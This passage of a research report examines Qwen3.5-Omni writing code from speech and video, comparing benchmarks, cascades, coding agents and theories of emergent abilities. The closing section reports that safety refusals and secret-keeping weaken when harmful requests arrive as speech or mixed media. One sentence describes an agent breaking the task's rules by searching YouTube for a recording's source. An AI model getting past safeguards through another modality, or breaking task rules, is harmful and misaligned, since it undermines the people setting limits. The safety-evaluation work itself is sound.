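| Transcript and silent video | 22.43 | 32.58 | 31.26 |
| Recording with sound | 29.56 | 49.14 | 51.08 |

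Adding silent video to the transcript made almost no difference to the finished pages. Giving the model the original recording raised the listing score by more than 16 points, even though the model had to recognise the speech itself instead of reading a human-written transcript. Unlike the transcript and silent video, the recording captures the timing of each word relative to the cursor.

To check whether Plus uses timing, the team shifted only the sound in 300 recordings, by five seconds. Plus's listing score fell from 48.39 to 34.66. Its score for identifying the target fell by 20.8 points, but its score for identifying the action fell by only 6.7. A model that ignored timing would have done equally well on both versions, so Plus must use when someone says "this" to work out what they mean, as its interleaved input allows.

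This result is better than the poor scores Xin and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash on requests that depend on a gesture. Plus is the larger model, and a cursor is probably easier to follow than a hand because it stays on the screen, has a fixed shape and touches the thing it points at.

Spoken instructions beat typed ones here only because the typed version left out the timing. When the team put start and end times in front of each instruction in the transcript, two models that take no sound got better at listing the changes. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 8.76 points and Grok 4.6 gained 14.98. The team didn't try this with Plus. A cascade that keeps the time of each phrase might recover much of what an ordinary transcript loses.

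### Tests of code from pictures, video and speech

Other benchmarks cover parts of the task and have better ways of checking the finished program. *Omni-I2C* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,080 charts, diagrams, web layouts and other pictures, and had models write code to reproduce each one. An AI judge compares each result with the original for style, layout, elements and text. A second judge checks the code against a fixed checklist and calculates the share of required functions, such as drawing a line or adding a legend, that are present and the share of exact values that are correct.

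The 13 models tested scored consistently lower on exact values than on functions. A chart can look right while its axis stops at 9 instead of 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code ran most often, 97.2% of the time, but even when a model's code ran, it often reproduced the picture inaccurately. Qwen3.5-Omni wasn't among the 13, but the related Qwen3-VL was, and its largest version led the open models on LaTeX, a language for typesetting documents.

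Zhou and colleagues also changed the pictures' colours, labels and coordinates, and sometimes replaced words with nonsense, so that models couldn't recite code from memory. A coding test with video needs the same precaution.

*AnimWeb-Bench* (2026) lists nine earlier benchmarks, of which five start from a single picture, one from pairs of pictures and three from video. AnimWeb-Bench has 124 animated pages. The model receives a video of the page along with its icons and images, and writes a single HTML file. Software then opens that file in a browser and records it, so that the two videos can be compared for motion as well as appearance. For example, the recording would show a menu appearing instantly instead of sliding in, but a screenshot taken afterwards would not.

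A page can match a video without responding correctly to its user, so *IWR-Bench* (2025) tests interactions using 113 recordings of people on real websites. After the model has rebuilt a site, a program repeats the recorded clicks and typing on the new version, and an AI judge compares screenshots from before and after each action. If clicking "add to basket" should raise a counter from 0 to 1, a page whose counter doesn't change fails. *Video2Code* (2026), which covers 85 real pages and 76 synthetic ones, also splits its recordings into separate interactions. It leaves out any interaction whose effect isn't visible in the video, since no model could be expected to reproduce it.

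These video tests measure how well the model rebuilds what a recording shows. In audio-visual vibe coding, a user may also ask for changes, for example by saying "like this, but with two players".

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) compares clean typed prompts with versions worded the way people talk. Casual wording, with its fillers and false starts, lowered scores by 4.5 points on average, and the more orderly wording of a prepared talk lowered them by 2.2. The largest drops were in coding, where Qwen3-8B, a small text model, lost 20.3 points on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Removing the fillers afterwards, or having a language model tidy the prompt, didn't recover the lost points.

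That loss appears even when the model only reads the words, so poor audio processing doesn't explain it. A spoken coding request can fail because the model handles sound poorly or because people explain programs less precisely aloud than in writing. Studies that convert typed questions to speech with a computer voice miss the second problem.

*Say What?* (2026) tests both students and an AI model. Students see a picture of a programming problem and describe it to the model by typing or speaking. The teacher's automatic tests then show clearly whether the resulting code works, without an AI judge.

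### A direct test

A direct test of audio-visual vibe coding could combine these methods. Each task would be a small program with an unusual rule, such as a snake that shrinks when it eats. The model would get the request in four forms:

- a full typed description
- a recording of someone reading the same description aloud
- a short spoken request, such as "make this game", with a clip that shows the rules
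- the same short spoken request without the clip

A script would then play each game. In the snake game, it could steer the snake towards the food and check that the snake's length drops from 5 to 4. The script has to find the length on the page, so every form of the request would include the same typed note with the name to use for it. The program would pass only if every check succeeded.

Forty tasks with five attempts each would produce 200 programs for each form of the request. Suppose the results looked like this.

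| Form of the request | Working programs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in full | 144 of 200 | 72% |
| Spoken in full | 132 of 200 | 66% |
| Short speech with clip | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| Short speech only | 30 of 200 | 15% |

The typed result shows how well the model programs when it has everything it needs. Its success rate is 6 points lower when it hears the description instead of reading it, and another 21 points lower when it has to get the rules from a clip. The clip is clearly useful, because the success rate drops by 30 points without it.

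Some of these gaps could be luck. Five attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of programs. Suppose the difference between typed and spoken success rates has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference over 40 tasks is then 25 / √40 ≈ 4 points, and the 95% margin is about 8. A 6-point gap falls within that margin, so it could easily be chance, while a 21-point gap with a similar spread is well outside it. With 160 tasks, the margin would shrink to about 4 points, and a 6-point gap would be convincing too.

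The repeated attempts also show whether retrying is likely to help. At a 45% success rate, 18 of the 40 games might work every time and the other 22 never, in which case retrying would be pointless. Alternatively, each game might work 45% of the time, so three attempts would produce at least one working version in 1 − 0.55³ ≈ 83% of cases.

The test would be more useful if the model had to list the rules before writing the code, since that helped Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus so much with web pages. It would also be more useful if people described the games in their own words instead of reading from a script, because real users will hesitate, correct themselves and leave out rules, such as what happens when the snake hits a wall.

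## Can other systems do the same?

Nearly eleven months before Alibaba announced Qwen3.5-Omni, Google demonstrated a model that turned videos into working apps, although users typed their requests. Several other omnimodal models can now edit web pages from narrated recordings, and two of Google's do it better than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. A coding model that can't process audio can also do much of this work from a transcript and still frames.

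### Code from video before March 2026

The idea of combining speech with pointing is much older than language models. Han and colleagues trace it to "Put-That-There", a 1980 system that used gestures to work out what a spoken "that" or "there" referred to. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of AI systems that combine code with pictures and video, traces attempts to recover a program's logic from video demonstrations to 2018.

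Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro can also write code from video. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) presented this as "Video to code" on 6 May 2025, using an app that builds an interactive lesson from a single YouTube video. Three days later, *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5* (Baddepudi, Yang and Lučić, 2025) explained how the app works. The model receives a link to the video and a typed prompt about how to analyse it, then writes a detailed specification for the lesson. The app sends that specification back to the model, which writes the code.

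In another demonstration, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote code directly from a video. A typed prompt asked it to animate the landmarks in a Google video using p5.js, a JavaScript graphics library. The animation showed the landmarks in the same order as the video. A single frame couldn't have shown that order, so this is better evidence of coding from video than the published accounts of Alibaba's snake game.

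The Google team says Gemini 2.5 can use sound and pictures together. The explanations in a lesson are mostly spoken, so the app probably relied on both. But the speech supplied the material to teach, while the instructions came from the typed prompt. In the snake game The Decoder described, the request was spoken.

Neither Google post calls the skill emergent or says whether Google trained the model on videos paired with code. Kilpatrick presents it as the result of combining better video understanding with coding. His account is consistent with the skill appearing without targeted training, but doesn't rule out such training.

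By June 2026, writing code from video was common enough for *Video2Code* to compare its system with Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3.1, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-VL. Each had to turn a recording of someone using a web page into a working page in one go, with no spoken request. *Video2Code* trained its system for this task, and Qwen had trained Qwen3-VL to write code from pictures.

The spoken request is therefore the part most likely to have been new in March 2026, but Qwen3.5-Omni may not have been the first model to handle one. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and it later beat Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus in a test of editing web pages from narrated recordings. The table shows the seven models in that test that took the sound and video directly as input and could complete the task. A model that left every page unchanged would score 20.

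| Model | Maker | Overall score | Requested edits made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 51.2 | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 34.1 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Alibaba | 29.6 | 11.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | 28.8 | 17.9% |
| Seed2.0 Lite | ByteDance | 28.3 | 11.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 24.1 | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | 16.6 | 0.04% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the judge, which could have biased the scores in its favour. But when Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro score 300 of the recordings, both still put it two to three points ahead of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Gemini 3.1 Pro could probably already do this when Alibaba made its announcement, but the team ran its tests in the summer, and Google may have updated the model since February. The test doesn't show whether any of these companies trained its model for the task.

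### Building a cascade

A cascade can also produce code from speech and video. For the earlier 60-second clip of a sketch, with its request at 31 seconds to "make this button green", it could work as follows:

1. A program such as ffmpeg, a free tool for cutting and converting media files, separates the soundtrack from the pictures.
2. A speech recogniser transcribes the soundtrack, ideally noting when each phrase starts and ends.
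3. The first program saves still frames from the video, perhaps one per second.
4. A coding model receives the transcript and the frames and writes the page.
5. The developer opens the page and sends any errors back to the coding model.

Many people already use a simpler version without video frames. Google's *Gemini 멀티미디어*, a page of tutorial videos, shows a dictation feature in Google AI Studio that lets users describe an app or request changes aloud. The feature removes filler words and mistakes before the coding model receives the prompt.

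A plain transcript omits the speaker's tone and, more importantly, the timing of the words. Without the timing, the coding model can't determine which of the 60 frames shows what "this" refers to.

In return, the developer can choose the best coding model available and check each step, for example by correcting a misheard word in the transcript before the model writes code.

Handing the coding to a separate model doesn't always help. It raised page-editing scores by 21.5 points for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 19.1 for Seed2.0 Lite, but lowered them by 1.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.9 for Grok 4.6. It makes most sense when a model is much better at interpreting requests than at carrying them out.

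Han and colleagues gave timed transcripts to two models without sound input, and the results show how well a cascade can make up for the lost timing. This table compares those models' scores on 300 recordings with those of two omnimodal models that received the original sound and video.

| Model | Input | Score for listing the changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Frames and plain transcript | 48.9 |
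| GPT-5.6 Sol | Frames and timed transcript | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | Frames and plain transcript | 40.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | Frames and timed transcript | 55.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Recording with sound | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Recording with sound | 47.7 |

With the times added, both models did clearly better than the omnimodal ones. But the comparison favors the cascade because people wrote the transcripts and divided them into one instruction per change. An automatic transcriber would make mistakes, and the coding model would have to work out where each request ended. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 may also be stronger models than the omnimodal ones.

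### Coding agents that choose their own tools

The cascade above extracts the same things from every recording, whereas a coding agent, which can write and run programs, can decide what to extract and go back to the recording for more. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents handle sound and video that their models can't take in directly.

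The team put each question's media files in an isolated Linux workspace and gave the agents only the question and the file locations. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Their models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly accepted text and images but not audio or video. The workspace had common media tools, and the agents could install others and search the web. They had one attempt at each question and no special instructions for handling media.

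In one question, the agent had to find the distance between two places, using a photograph of a campus tour sign at Baylor University and an audio guide to a sports facility in Texas. It identified Baylor from the photograph, but its first speech recogniser produced nothing intelligible. It then tried to look up the source of the recording on YouTube, which broke the rules. Finally it installed Whisper, a speech-recognition program, and got "Cheer Athletics, Plano". It calculated a distance of 168.84 kilometres and gave the correct answer of 169.

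The study used four benchmarks. OmniGAIA has 360 questions like this one, many of which need facts from the web. SocialOmni tests whether a model understands social situations and can identify the people in them. LVOmniBench uses long videos, and VideoZeroBench has especially hard questions about video. All figures are percentages.

| System | OmniGAIA | SocialOmni, level 1 | LVOmniBench | VideoZeroBench |
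|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (omnimodal) | 66.1 | 90 | 69 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (omnimodal) | 38.7 | 88 | 46 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 agent, highest effort | 75.0 | 75 | 57 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.4 agent, high effort | 61.4 | 72 | 58 | 27.2 |
| Same agent, no direct view of images | 64.4 | 74 | 41 | 19.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 68.6 | 54 | 40 | not run |

The best agent beat every omnimodal model on OmniGAIA and VideoZeroBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 11 points on LVOmniBench, but the team used only the first 100 questions, so that lead could be chance. Its 15-point lead over the best GPT-5.4 agent on SocialOmni is more convincing. Chen and colleagues conclude that omnimodal models do better when a task depends on fine timing or on matching sound with pictures. The agents used far fewer tokens on average because they extracted only the parts of a recording they needed.

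The OmniGAIA result for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus needs some caution because Qwen's own figure, 57.2%, is 18.5 points higher than that result. The two teams may have given the model different tools. The GPT-5.4 agent would be well ahead of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on either figure.

The benchmarks also allow shortcuts. The GPT-5.4 agent did slightly better on OmniGAIA without a direct view of images, so many questions evidently don't require looking at the picture. At its two lowest effort settings, the agent searched the web about six to eight times per OmniGAIA question but ran Whisper on fewer than one in ten questions. Web searches help much less with a filmed coding request, because an agent can't look up the person's sketch or which button they pointed at.

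None of the four benchmarks involves writing a program from a spoken request, so the study is only indirect evidence about audio-visual vibe coding. The approach should suit that task in some ways. An agent could find the word "this" at 31 seconds, extract ten frames from the surrounding second and look for the finger, whereas Qwen3.5-Omni would have only about two frames at its default setting. The agent could also open the finished page and test the button. But these steps take time, and the agent's weaker results on SocialOmni suggest it might struggle to match speech with gestures. The team tested only recorded files and warns that its findings don't carry over directly to live interaction.

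Chen and colleagues also examined 200 runs by hand. They broke down the OmniGAIA errors of four agents. For three of them, the most common problem was finding or recalling facts, which caused 35% to 43% of the errors. Written advice on how to approach such tasks raised the high-effort GPT-5.4 agent's OmniGAIA score from 61.4% to as much as 76.7%. The best advice came from another agent that had studied logs of earlier attempts.

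Making something from a recording is harder than answering questions about it. The team wrote 50 tasks of this kind, such as cutting a 60- to 90-second highlight reel of one player from a 90-minute football broadcast. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, passed 24% of them.

### Qwen3.8-Omni and direct training

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash on 18 September 2026. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026) reported improvements in coding and in agent work with sound and video. The model's paper, *Qwen3.8-Omni*, makes clear that the team worked on these skills deliberately this time.

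According to the paper, post-training emphasised long tasks "across text, vision, and audiovisual settings", covering reasoning, coding and agent work. The model practised in environments where it could run code. Reinforcement learning covered text, vision, audio and mixed inputs, and for long agent tasks the reward depended on whether the model succeeded. The published account of Qwen3.5-Omni's last training stage mentions only problems in conversation, and doesn't mention a reward for working code.

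Qwen therefore very probably trained the new model directly on agent work with sound and video. It is less clear whether Qwen also trained it to write code from filmed requests. The paper lists coding among the tasks and audiovisual material among the inputs, but describes no example that combines them. The team also says its training helped agent skills transfer from text to audio and video, so it doesn't attribute all of the improvement to direct practice.

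The new model did better than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus on every test in this table.

| Test | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Gain | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench-MM (agent tasks with media) | 34.5 | 71.0 | 36.5 | 58.9 |
| AgenticVBench (video post-production) | 14.5 | 36.8 | 22.3 | 45.0 |
| OmniGAIA (questions needing web search) | 57.2 | 74.0 | 16.8 | 78.6 |
| UniClawBench (general agent tasks) | 67.1 | 69.6 | 2.5 | 69.0 |
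| Editing web pages from narrated recordings | 29.6 | 56.7 | 27.1 | 57.0 |
| Listing the changes requested in them | 49.1 | 51.6 | 2.5 | 50.8 |

凤凰网科技 reported the gains of 36.5 and 22.3 points under the heading of audio-video agents, coding and long tasks, but neither test specifically measures coding from spoken requests. WildClawBench-MM consists of the tasks in a larger set that involve images, video or audio, and AgenticVBench is about finishing videos. The web-page results are much closer to audio-visual vibe coding.

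On those, the model's direct editing score nearly doubled, while its score for listing the changes hardly moved. It seems to have become much better at carrying out requests, but only slightly better at understanding them. Its score on typed programming problems in LiveCodeBench rose from 65.6 to 92.6, about as much as its editing score did.

Thinking mode probably accounts for some of the gain too. The real-time version of the new model and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus both lack it. On direct editing, the real-time version scored 45.1, which is 15.5 points above Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 11.6 below the standard version. The real-time version may differ in other ways, so these figures are only a rough guide.

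Qwen has also adopted the agent approach. When Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash used tools to find and replay relevant parts of a video, its score on LVOmniBench rose from 63.3 to 73.6. Its score on OmniVideoBench, another video benchmark, rose from 63.4 to 67.8 while it used 46% fewer tokens. In Qwen-Live-Harness, the team's open-source software for live conversations, the omnimodal model talks to the user and can pass jobs to Qwen Code, Codex or Claude Code. A separate coding agent may therefore handle a spoken coding request, much as in a cascade.

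Even if Qwen trained the new model on filmed coding requests, it may not have trained the old one that way. Developers often notice that a model can do something, then train it to do that well. The old model was poor at direct editing, so Qwen had plenty to improve.

The gains also don't show how much direct training contributed, because Qwen changed the underlying language model, the mix of training data and the use of thinking mode at the same time. For example, text's share of tokens in the general pretraining stage rose from about 21% to 42%. To isolate the effect of direct training, Qwen would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with audio-visual coding examples and one without.

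If the new model was trained directly on spoken or video coding requests, it would be less useful for studying cross-modal transfer, because that training could explain any good programs it writes. Qwen3.5-Omni is the better test case if its training really contained no such examples.

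## Was the ability emergent, and could it have been predicted?

The Qwen team probably didn't plan for Qwen3.5-Omni to write code from speech and video, so many people would call the ability emergent. The technical definition is narrower and concerns how an ability changes as models grow. Qwen hasn't published the measurements that would show whether this ability meets that definition.

### Two meanings of "emergent"

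The technical definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). By this definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph against model size, test scores stay near the level of guessing and then climb steeply. In three-digit addition, a well-known example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (cited in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025, *Large Language Models and Emergence*).

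Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. By that definition, building a snake game from a filmed request would be emergent even if a small model could also do it without targeted training, but it would not be emergent in Wei's sense.

Krakauer and colleagues think both uses are too loose. In the study of complex systems, emergence means that a system reorganises so that a simpler description of it works. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and volume to predict its flow, without tracking molecules. By that standard, test scores alone couldn't show whether Qwen3.5-Omni's ability is emergent. Researchers would have to look inside the model, and Alibaba hasn't released the weights.

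Qwen's statement that it "observed the emergence of a new capability" best fits the looser meaning. The team links the capability to larger-scale training, so it may also have intended the technical meaning. But the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives no audio-visual coding result for a smaller model. Whether even the looser meaning applies depends on what counts as training for the task, since Qwen did train the model on code, speech and video.

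### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in model ability come from how researchers score models. If a task has many steps and a model gets credit only when every step is right, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump.

Suppose a Snake game has 20 parts, such as the snake's movement, the food and the score, and works only if all of them are right. If the model gets each part right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the game works with probability *p*²⁰.

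| Chance that each part is right | Average number of faulty parts | Chance that the program works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

A team that made ten attempts with the 0.80 model would have an 89% chance of seeing no working program, and might conclude that the model couldn't do the task. With the 0.95 model, the team would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one working program. The ability would seem to have appeared suddenly, although the average number of faulty parts had only dropped from four to one.

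Real mistakes aren't independent, because mishearing one word could spoil three parts of a program at once. When mistakes cluster, more programs work than the table shows, and the jump is less steep. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation also wrongly treats mistakes as independent, but it still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

They also tested the idea on GPT-3 models of different sizes. On four-digit addition, accuracy jumped with model size when an answer counted only if every digit was right. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers instead, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

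This objection applies directly to Alibaba's demonstrations, because a program either works or doesn't. An earlier Omni model might have written most of a snake game correctly without ever producing a playable one.

### Evidence that some jumps are real

Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. They called this explanation incomplete because jumps also occur in classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues consider multiple-choice scoring all-or-nothing too. A model could raise the probability of the right option from 10% to 24% and still get no credit, because another option remains more likely.

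*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two large multiple-choice exams by the probability they assigned to the right option, which gives credit for gradual progress. The scores still rose sharply only once the models' average error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

Chance also affects whether an ability appears, because training starts from random parameters, and most studies of scale train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of each at random, and trained them on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored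 at least 25%, the level of guessing. All the copies of a model three times larger scored around 25% or higher. The split also appeared under continuous scoring, so strict marking didn't cause it.

The chance that a model learns a skill can rise gradually with size, even when performance jumps from one individual model to the next. If 20% of small models and 80% of large ones learn a skill, a team that trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing the skill only in the large one.

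Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar jumps within single training runs. They studied ten versions of each of five small models, using copies saved throughout training. On a task of repeating an earlier string, the models that succeeded did so abruptly, at a different point in each run. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, but all those with at least 160 million parameters did.

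The jump came when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the team copied those attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared early. Following a filmed request also depends on attention, for instance to connect the word "this" with a fingertip, so a model could plausibly learn that step suddenly too. But the largest model in the study had 410 million parameters, and the tasks were far simpler than writing a program.

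### What Qwen would have to measure

Three experiments would show much more clearly whether audio-visual vibe coding was emergent:

- **Different models:** Qwen could give the same test to Qwen3-Omni, Flash and Plus. Scores near zero for the smaller models and a much higher one for Plus would fit the technical definition.
- **Training checkpoints:** Qwen could test copies of Plus saved at different points in training. This would show whether the ability rose suddenly, and at which stage. If it appeared only after text-to-audio distillation, that stage would deserve more of the credit than scale.
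- **Removed data:** Qwen could train a version without any examples of audio-visual coding. If that version did equally well, the ability must have come from other training. If it did much worse, the claim that the model learned without targeted training would be wrong.

The technical report contains none of these. Outsiders could run the first, since they have access to all three models (Qwen3-Omni, Flash and Plus). The result would be hard to interpret, though, because Qwen3-Omni also differs from Plus in design and training data. Flash and Plus are a closer match, but two sizes are too few to show the shape of a curve. Each model would also need to be tested on a typed version of every task, because Flash is worse at programming even when the request is typed.

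The test should record how many parts of each program are correct as well as whether the whole program works. If the share of correct parts rose steadily while the number of working programs jumped, all-or-nothing scoring would explain the jump.

Removing data would be the most expensive experiment, because Qwen would have to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Qwen could save money by repeating only post-training, where examples of filmed requests would most likely be, or by using a smaller model.

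### Xiaomi's curves for speech

The Chinese company Xiaomi made a similar claim about MiMo-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters that understands and produces speech. Like Qwen, Xiaomi trained on more than 100 million hours of recordings, but it also published graphs of how the model's scores changed during training. In *MiMo-Audio* (2025), scores on four tasks stayed negligible until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training, then rose sharply and levelled off. The tasks were answering typed exam questions aloud, answering spoken ones aloud, converting one speaker's voice into another's, and translating speech into speech.

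These curves follow one model through training. They are evidence of a sudden change as the amount of data grew, but they don't show that smaller models lack the abilities. A single training run also can't show how much the timing depends on luck.

All four tasks also require the model to speak. Xiaomi trained it to produce speech only in the second of two pretraining stages. Until it could speak intelligibly, it would have scored close to zero on all four tasks, regardless of its other abilities. A single improvement in speaking could therefore explain all four jumps. The Xiaomi team similarly suggests that a shared speech skill was emerging. None of the four tasks tests answering spoken questions in writing, which is much closer to coding from speech.

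Xiaomi gives better evidence than Qwen that some tasks were new to its model. It lists the seven types of task used in the second stage of training, and neither voice conversion nor speech translation is among them. The training recordings could still have contained examples of these tasks, such as interpreters at work. Xiaomi's model also received 16 worked examples in each prompt for these two tasks, whereas Qwen says its model codes directly from the user's instructions.

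### Could someone have predicted it?

An evaluator who knew how Qwen built the model could easily have guessed that it might write code from speech and video. Alibaba had already advertised that its earlier models could write code from sketches and video, so once Qwen connected an audio encoder to Qwen3.5, spoken requests were an obvious next test.

Some theories also predict that combined skills will follow from separate ones. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, uses a simple formula. If a model has probability *p* of learning each of *n* basic skills in one unit of training, the probability that it has all of them after *t* units is

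(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ.

Suppose three skills, such as understanding speech, understanding video and coding, each have *p* = 0.05. After 10 units, the model has a 40% chance of knowing a given skill but only a 6% chance of knowing all three. After 60 units, the chances are 95% and 87%. The chance of knowing all three rises slowly at first and then catches up, so the combined ability can surprise people who aren't tracking the separate skills.

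*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) predicts that if a model is competent at single skills, a tenfold increase in size will make it similarly competent at pairs of skills, and another tenfold increase will do the same for groups of four.

A model can learn individual skills and still fail to combine them. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers taught a small Qwen model several skills separately. It scored 100% on each skill alone, but its median score on pairs was 0%, and no pair reached 10%. Qwen3.5-Omni is far larger and learned from mixed material, so it had a much better chance of combining its skills. Still, the result shows why evaluators would have to test a combination rather than assume it works.

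In simple cases, it is possible to predict when an ability will appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied 30 small language models with identical settings. The point at which each model learned to look back at the previous token predicted when it would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match in order). The warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance. But Howe knew which ability to watch for and which simpler skill came before it. In an artificial language where looking back was useful for other reasons, that signal alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the model couldn't learn the later ability.

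Predicting how well Qwen3.5-Omni would code from recordings was much harder. Its scores on the separate skills gave little indication that the Plus version would do so badly at editing web pages directly from narrated recordings.

### Testing before release

If skills carry over from text to speech and video, a developer who tests only typed prompts will miss some of what a model can do. Text-only safety tests can also miss failures, because a model that refuses a harmful request in writing might comply when someone says it aloud.

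Refusals of plainly harmful requests seem to carry over well to speech. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave speech models the same requests as text and as audio. Every open model they tested, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio, refused more than 91% of the requests. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% in English text and 92.1% in clear speech.

Other safeguards did worse. Gemini 3 Pro revealed secrets such as account numbers and software passwords in 23.9% of typed cases and 81.2% of spoken cases with varied voices and background noise. Qwen3-Omni revealed them about 70% of the time in both text and speech, so its safeguard was already weak in text.

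The models did especially badly when only the sound revealed the risk, such as a child's voice asking how to use a power drill. When the typed request stated that the speaker was a child, the safest answers from three text models took this into account 92.5% of the time. When the child's voice was the only clue, the best speech model took it into account 49.3% of the time, and Qwen3-Omni without thinking mode did so 0.5% of the time.

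Refusals also weaken when a request combines several kinds of input. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 omnimodal models on 972 harmful requests, each in 24 forms. The table shows the results for Qwen3-Omni, counting only requests that it understood.

| Form of the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of input | 11.2% | 74.6% |
| Text with sound, an image or a video | 21.5% | 57.8% |
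| Text with sound and an image or video | 24.2% | 62.4% |

Harmful answers more than doubled between the first row and the last. The increase was proportionally smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 7.3% to 11.3%. Only 54 of the 972 requests concerned malware, so these averages are weak evidence about harmful coding requests in particular.

On this evidence, plain refusals carry over to speech about as well as factual knowledge does, and both refusals and skills become less reliable when a request mixes sound and pictures. More safety training helps, but mostly with the kind of input it covers. When Pan and colleagues trained another model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, on typed safety examples, the training closed 48% of the gap to a perfect safety score on typed requests, but only 26% on requests that combined text, an image and speech. Training on images with text closed 51% of the gap on those combined requests,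 although it included no speech.

Neither study tested Qwen3.5-Omni, and the model's technical report contains no safety evaluation. The report gives an overall score for VoiceBench, which includes some harmful requests, but no separate result for them. The Qwen team may have run safety tests without publishing them. A suitable test, Omni-SafetyBench, first appeared seven months before the model's release, and researchers at Alibaba's own Tongyi Lab helped create it.

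An evaluator could have guessed this ability, so it is weak evidence that testing before release is hopeless. Four kinds of input allow only 15 possible combinations, and software can easily turn existing typed tests into speech. Tests that depend on pointing or movement take more work, because someone has to record them. Partial credit would make both kinds of test more useful. In the 20-part example, a developer who saw the success rate per part rise from 0.80 to 0.90 would know the model was improving, even while seven in eight of its programs still failed.
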